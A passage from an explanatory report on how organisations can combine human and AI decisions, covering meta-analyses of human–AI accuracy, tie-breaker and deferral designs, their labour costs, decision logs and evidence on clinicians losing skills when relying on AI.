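People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better party alone. Cabrera and colleagues used the same set-up for two tasks and found that the combination was less accurate than the AI on one and more accurate than either party on the other. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI that was 73% accurate. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that was again 73% accurate.

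In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains this pattern by saying that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People in this position tend to stay close to their first answer and improve on it a little. That small improvement is enough to make the combined decision more accurate than either party alone if the person started ahead of the AI, but not if they started far behind.

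The −0.23 therefore mostly reflects advisor designs and provides little evidence about arbitration or deferral. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

The results also varied widely, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital or office. Many experiments measured only overall accuracy, not how serious the errors were. The baseline is also slightly harsh, because in a small experiment the party that scored higher may have been partly lucky, and the combination had to beat that score. The studies came out too early to include much generative AI.

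The same researchers have since addressed that last gap in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find, read and summarise experiments on generative AI, adding new ones as they appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Without outlying experiments, the shortfall was smaller (−0.20) but still statistically significant.

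The shortfall estimate is based on only 54 experiments, because most of the papers didn't measure the AI alone. Without that comparison, a study can't detect complementarity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools 21 results, has the same limitation. It finds that people with generative AI were modestly more creative than people without it (+0.27), but doesn't show that they were more creative than the AI alone.

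*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing decisions, but the finding is exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Feedback and conversation

People can build up their own rough record of when they and the machine are right if they learn the right answer after each case. But when Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they found that only 10 had told participants the right answers. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

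Results were somewhat better with feedback, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better party (−0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (+0.30), although its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may help only after people have seen which ones accompany wrong answers. No experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

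Conversation with a machine may also improve accuracy more than one-way advice does. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above GPT-4o's own, and talking to Llama raised it by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

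Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing the right party.

The two experiments used different questions and different AI systems, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference. A model that gets several attempts at a problem may also do better than it did when tested alone, which would make the person's contribution look larger than it was. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the questions, so people had far more errors to correct than they would with a model that was wrong on 5%.

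## Choosing a design by accuracy, extra work, delay and responsibility

An organisation has to choose a design for its own task, and accuracy is only one of the things that vary between the eight cases:

| Case | Who settles disputes | What each side knows | Time | Extra human work | Data needed | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection in Allegheny County | Screener, plus a supervisor at high scores | Screener: details of the call. Model: patterns in past cases | Enough to read the records | Supervisor's review | Past reports and court removals | The county |
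| Doctor advised by an AI | The same doctor | Doctor: the patient, if present. AI: patterns in many cases | Minutes | A second look | Answers before and after advice | The doctor |
| Legal power to override | A competent person | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Oversight, or a review of each refusal | System logs | The organisation and the overseer |
| Aircraft collision warnings | TCAS | Controller: other traffic. TCAS: altitudes, updated every second | 15 to 35 seconds | None | Transponder signals | The flight crew |
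| NHS breast screening | Two arbitrators | People: earlier scans. AI: signs that people miss | Not urgent | More arbitration, less reading overall | Years of follow-up | The screening service |
| Tie-breaker | A second person | Both usually see the same material | Enough for another reading | One reading per dispute | None to run it, a joint record to test it | The people who judged the case |
| CoDoC | A rule, before anyone disagrees | Both see the scan | Not urgent | Less than before | Past scores, readings and outcomes | The hospital, where the AI decides alone |
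| Blood clot | Doctor and patient | Doctor: the patient's account. Machine: results in similar patients | Minutes to hours | A conversation | Treatment trials | The doctor |

The last column is a simplification, since a court might also hold an employer or a manufacturer liable.

The cases don't support a general ranking of designs, partly because their baselines differ. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists and an AI had labelled separately. When the AI and one specialist read first and a second specialist settled disputes, each photograph needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings. With two specialists reading first, it needed 2.00 to 2.10. Adding the AI as a first reader would therefore roughly halve the human readings at a clinic that now uses two readers,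 but increase them by 2% to 11% at a clinic that uses one.

The cases also measure success differently. The Colorado trial counted hospital visits, the NHS study counted cancers over 39 months, and the blood clot case has no agreed right answer. The evidence varies in strength too, because researchers ran randomised trials in Colorado and Sweden but tested the tie-breaker and CoDoC by recombining old answers. Some designs are not open to everyone. A pilot has no time for arbitration, and an Arizona insurer is not allowed to leave a refusal of care to software.

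### Sorting tasks into four zones

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu sort tasks by how accurate the person and the machine are relative to each other, and by how far their errors complement each other. Crossing the two gives four zones. The arithmetic of disputed cases suggests a starting point for each:

| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person more accurate | The person decides | The person decides, with the machine as a check |
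| Machine more accurate | The machine decides | Combine them, if someone can tell when the person is right |

The tuberculosis X-rays from Dhaka are a good test of whether the second property matters. All five AI products were more accurate than the radiologists, so they all belong in the bottom row. But deferring some cases to the radiologists helped with only three of the products, a difference that relative accuracy could not have predicted. The researchers found it by comparing the products' answers with the radiologists' answers on the same patients. A hospital needs a joint record of this kind to place its own task in a zone.

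*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* provides further evidence for the second property. It combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses with those of language models. Adding a single doctor improved every model, even though the average doctor was less accurate than most of the models. Correct diagnoses tended to match, while wrong ones were spread over many possibilities. A yes-or-no task lacks this advantage because two parties who are both wrong always give the same answer.

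Combining human and machine decisions can help when the two make different errors, but it doesn't always. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people could have corrected many of GPT-5-mini's errors, but the AI's confidence did not indicate which ones, so the combination gained almost nothing. The machine may therefore be the better choice to handle a task alone, even when the task is in the bottom right zone.

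A single task can also fall into more than one zone. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* grouped scans by an AI's confidence. Radiologists were least accurate on the scans the AI rated low-risk with the most confidence, because they flagged many harmless ones. A service might let the AI clear this low-risk group and have people read the rest.

### A formula for each design

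Cabitza and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, offer a chart called a nomogram that picks the most accurate of five designs. It requires the person's accuracy (*H*), the machine's accuracy (*A*) and "appropriate reliance" (*R*), which measures how well people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The chart compares these predictions:

| Design | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | *H* |
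| Machine alone | *A* |
| Tie-breaker | *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H* |
| Advice shown from the start | The larger of *A* and *R* |
| Advice shown after a first answer | *H* × *A* + {*H* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*) × *A*} × *R* |

The researchers checked the chart against four studies of doctors reading knee scans, ECGs, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. The chart correctly predicted the most accurate design in each study, which was the tie-breaker in three and advice from the start for ECGs. Doctors reading ECGs on their own were right only 54% of the time, so adding a second doctor helped little. The predicted accuracy of the best design in each study was within five percentage points of its actual accuracy.

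The chart is much less reliable about the designs that didn't win. Putting the published values into the last formula gives these results for doctors who answered before seeing the advice:

| Study | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 70% | 77% |
| ECGs | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77% | 88% |
| Endoscopy | 80% | 80% |

One likely reason is that the paper defines *R* as a share of all cases, but the formula uses it as a share of disputed cases. The radiologists who read knee scans settled 49% of their disputes correctly. Using 0.49 for *R* instead of the paper's 0.27 gives a prediction of 78%, close to the observed 77%. A hospital using the formula should therefore enter the share of disputes that its own doctors settle correctly.

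Two of the other formulas are too optimistic. The formula for advice shown from the start never predicts a result below the machine's own accuracy, although people with AI often do worse than the AI alone when it is more accurate than they are. Only two of the four studies tried that design, so the chart's recommendation against it in the other two is untested. The tie-breaker formula assumes that errors are independent. It predicts 912 right answers in the 1,000-case example, whereas the success rates of tie-breakers in recorded data suggest 854.

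Cabitza and colleagues advise considering human effort, dependence on the AI and the risk that people lose their skills, as well as accuracy. Their ratings of each design on the first three are their own judgments, not measurements. For spinal X-rays, the tie-breaker design scored 89% for accuracy and advice after a first answer scored 88%. Because the difference is so small, they would choose the second design, which they think protects skills better.

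### Six tests in order

Neither method covers values, deadlines or the law, so it makes sense to ask about these before calculating anything. An answer early in this list can make the later questions unnecessary:

1. Is the dispute about facts or values? If it is about values, the people who will live with the outcome should decide how much each result matters. Any dispute about facts goes on to the next test.
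2. Is there time for another opinion? If not, the organisation should decide in advance who prevails and train everyone to follow that rule.
3. Is one party better on nearly all cases, including the disputed ones? If so, that party should decide, where the law allows, and someone should check a sample.
4. Is there a joint record? If not, the organisation should usually keep its present decision-maker and run the machine in the background until it has one.
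5. Can anyone settle disputes above the break-even share? If not, the more accurate party should decide, unless a deferral rule does better.
6. Does the gain justify the labour?

The patient with the blood clot raises the first question, because no record of accuracy can show whether a clot is worse than a bleed. The second question settles the choice for collision warnings. For children's fractures, the radiologists were usually right when most of them contradicted the AI, so the answer to the third question favours an override rule. Allegheny County cannot answer the fourth question because it never learns what would have happened to a family under the other decision. It could follow Colorado's example and randomise access to the score. Breast screening services can work through the questions as far as the sixth.

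People are most likely to stop too soon at the third test. If the JAMA article on autonomous AI is right, many medical tasks need no human check once AI is consistently better. But epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that nearly all the data behind this argument come from written cases and simulated tasks. Two of the article's four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. Most of the studies used models older than today's reasoning models, so they probably understate what AI can do now. The argument may still be right, but a hospital would need results from its own patients before acting on it.

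The fifth test is hard to pass. In the 1,000-case example, a combined system has to settle more than 60% of disputes correctly to beat the machine. In earlier experiments, on average, a person who received advice settled 52% correctly and a tie-breaker settled 62%.

One organisation may need several designs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, but doctors read them first when teaching trainees.

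### What a tie-breaker costs

These are the results for the 1,000-case example, using the same average rates:

| Design | Right answers | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| Person with advice | 831 | 1,000, plus second looks |
| Machine alone | 850 | 0 |
| Tie-breaker | 854 | 1,250 |

Compared with the advisor design, the tie-breaker adds 250 readings and 23 right answers, or about 11 readings for each extra right answer. If a reading takes five minutes, each extra right answer takes 54 minutes of skilled work. That is a reasonable amount of work for a decision about cancer, but too much for one about a hotel review.

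The tie-breaker gets only four more cases right than the machine alone and takes 1,250 readings, or about 312 for each additional correct case. An organisation that accepts this much work must have another reason to involve people, such as a legal duty or doubts about whether the machine will stay accurate. Deferral could be more efficient. It would get 895 cases right with 250 readings if the machine's scores divided the cases as neatly as in the three-band example.

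The comparison with the advisor design also depends on how much work a second look takes. Cabitza and colleagues count it as a full decision, so the advisor design needs 2,000 decisions when the person answers first and then reviews every case. On that count, the tie-breaker design requires less work. The two designs require the same amount of work if each second look takes a quarter as long as a first reading.

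All these figures treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Here are two invented ways in which a tie-breaker could produce the same 23 extra right answers:

| Effect of the tie-breaker | Harm avoided if errors count equally | Harm avoided if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 fewer misses, 7 more false alarms | 23 | 293 |
| 5 more misses, 28 fewer false alarms | 23 | −22 |

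With the second set of weights, the first tie-breaker takes 250 readings and avoids as much harm as 293 false alarms would cause. The second tie-breaker also takes 250 readings but does more harm than good. The hospital therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately before it can judge what a tie-breaker is worth.

The Scottish screening service had to review about 122 disputed scans for each extra cancer it found. A service may well accept that much extra work to find a cancer, though hardly anyone would accept it to correct an ordinary error.

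A service can also change the balance of errors by adjusting the machine. In Baek and colleagues' study, specialists corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms about age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, but only 3% to 30% of its misses. This suggests setting the AI to flag cases readily and relying on people to remove the false alarms. With one pair of specialists, a more sensitive setting raised the share of diseased images found from 85.4% to 94.0%, while specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. The pair found about 82 more diseased images and raised about 143 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm and the extra readings add little work. Two of the study's four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

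### What to record and when to choose again

A useful log includes the person's first answer, recorded before they saw the machine's, and the machine's answer, score and software version. It also includes the final decision, who made it, the reason for overruling either side, the time taken and, once known, the correct answer. An organisation can then calculate how often each side was right when they disagreed and how much work the disagreements caused.

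The log should include cases where the person and the machine agreed. *Reply to*, a letter in an exchange about how to classify errors in AI-assisted diagnosis, points out that doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer that the AI shares, which happened in 3.9% of the cases in its data. A log of disputes alone would miss these errors and cases where both the doctor and the AI were wrong from the start. Finding cases where both were wrong requires checking a random sample of agreed cases.

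An organisation should reconsider its design after a software update, a change in staff or patients, or an unexplained rise or fall in disputes. Suppose a new version of the machine in the 1,000-case example gets 950 cases right instead of 850, while the person still gets 800. They might now agree on 770 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Of the other 210 cases, the machine would be right in 180 and the person in 30. The design with a tie-breaker narrowly beat the old machine, but with the same tie-breaker success rates as before it would now get about 912 cases right, 38 fewer than the new machine alone.

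With advice, however, Amin and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate update could make people and AI perform worse together, because people relied on the AI too much. They argue that an AI should be judged by how much it adds to what its user already knows, which can't be determined from its accuracy alone. A hospital therefore still needs to test an update, even if the manufacturer reports better results.

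### Whether people keep the skill to overrule

Under an override rule, the final decisions are only as accurate as the people making them. If their accuracy in the 1,000-case example fell from 80% to 74%, the organisation would get 60 more cases wrong, however good its machine was. People who never see the machine's answers keep practising on every case, so the risk of losing skill is greater where staff use AI every day and keep the power to overrule it as a safeguard. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become good enough to notice its mistakes, though it found no direct evidence of skill loss in ultrasound.

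The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where experienced endoscopists had an AI tool that flagged growths called adenomas during colonoscopies on some days. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for more research, not proof, because comparing two periods can't rule out other changes between them.

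A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
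| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced endoscopists did better with the tool, but when the researchers adjusted for who did each examination, almost none of that improvement lasted after the tool was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Skill or attention might drop while people rely on a tool and recover afterwards. That would reassure a hospital planning to give up its AI, but most hospitals will have staff who, like the Polish doctors, use AI regularly and sometimes have to work without it.

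The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Its results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The others had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss.

People can also fail to acquire a skill. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. Finding errors is the skill an overseer needs, though a trial of one short task is only weak evidence of what happens over a career.

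Health leaders disagree about how much this matters. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference where Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to keep for when AI is not there. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong, but the technology improved and they seldom needed to.

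Chehade's colleagues no longer needed the old skill because better tools took over the work it was for, but an override rule assumes that people will still need their skill at working without the machine. A hospital that keeps such a rule should schedule regular sessions without AI to give doctors practice and to measure how accurate they are alone. If their unaided accuracy falls, the hospital will have to retrain them or stop relying on them to catch the machine's errors.
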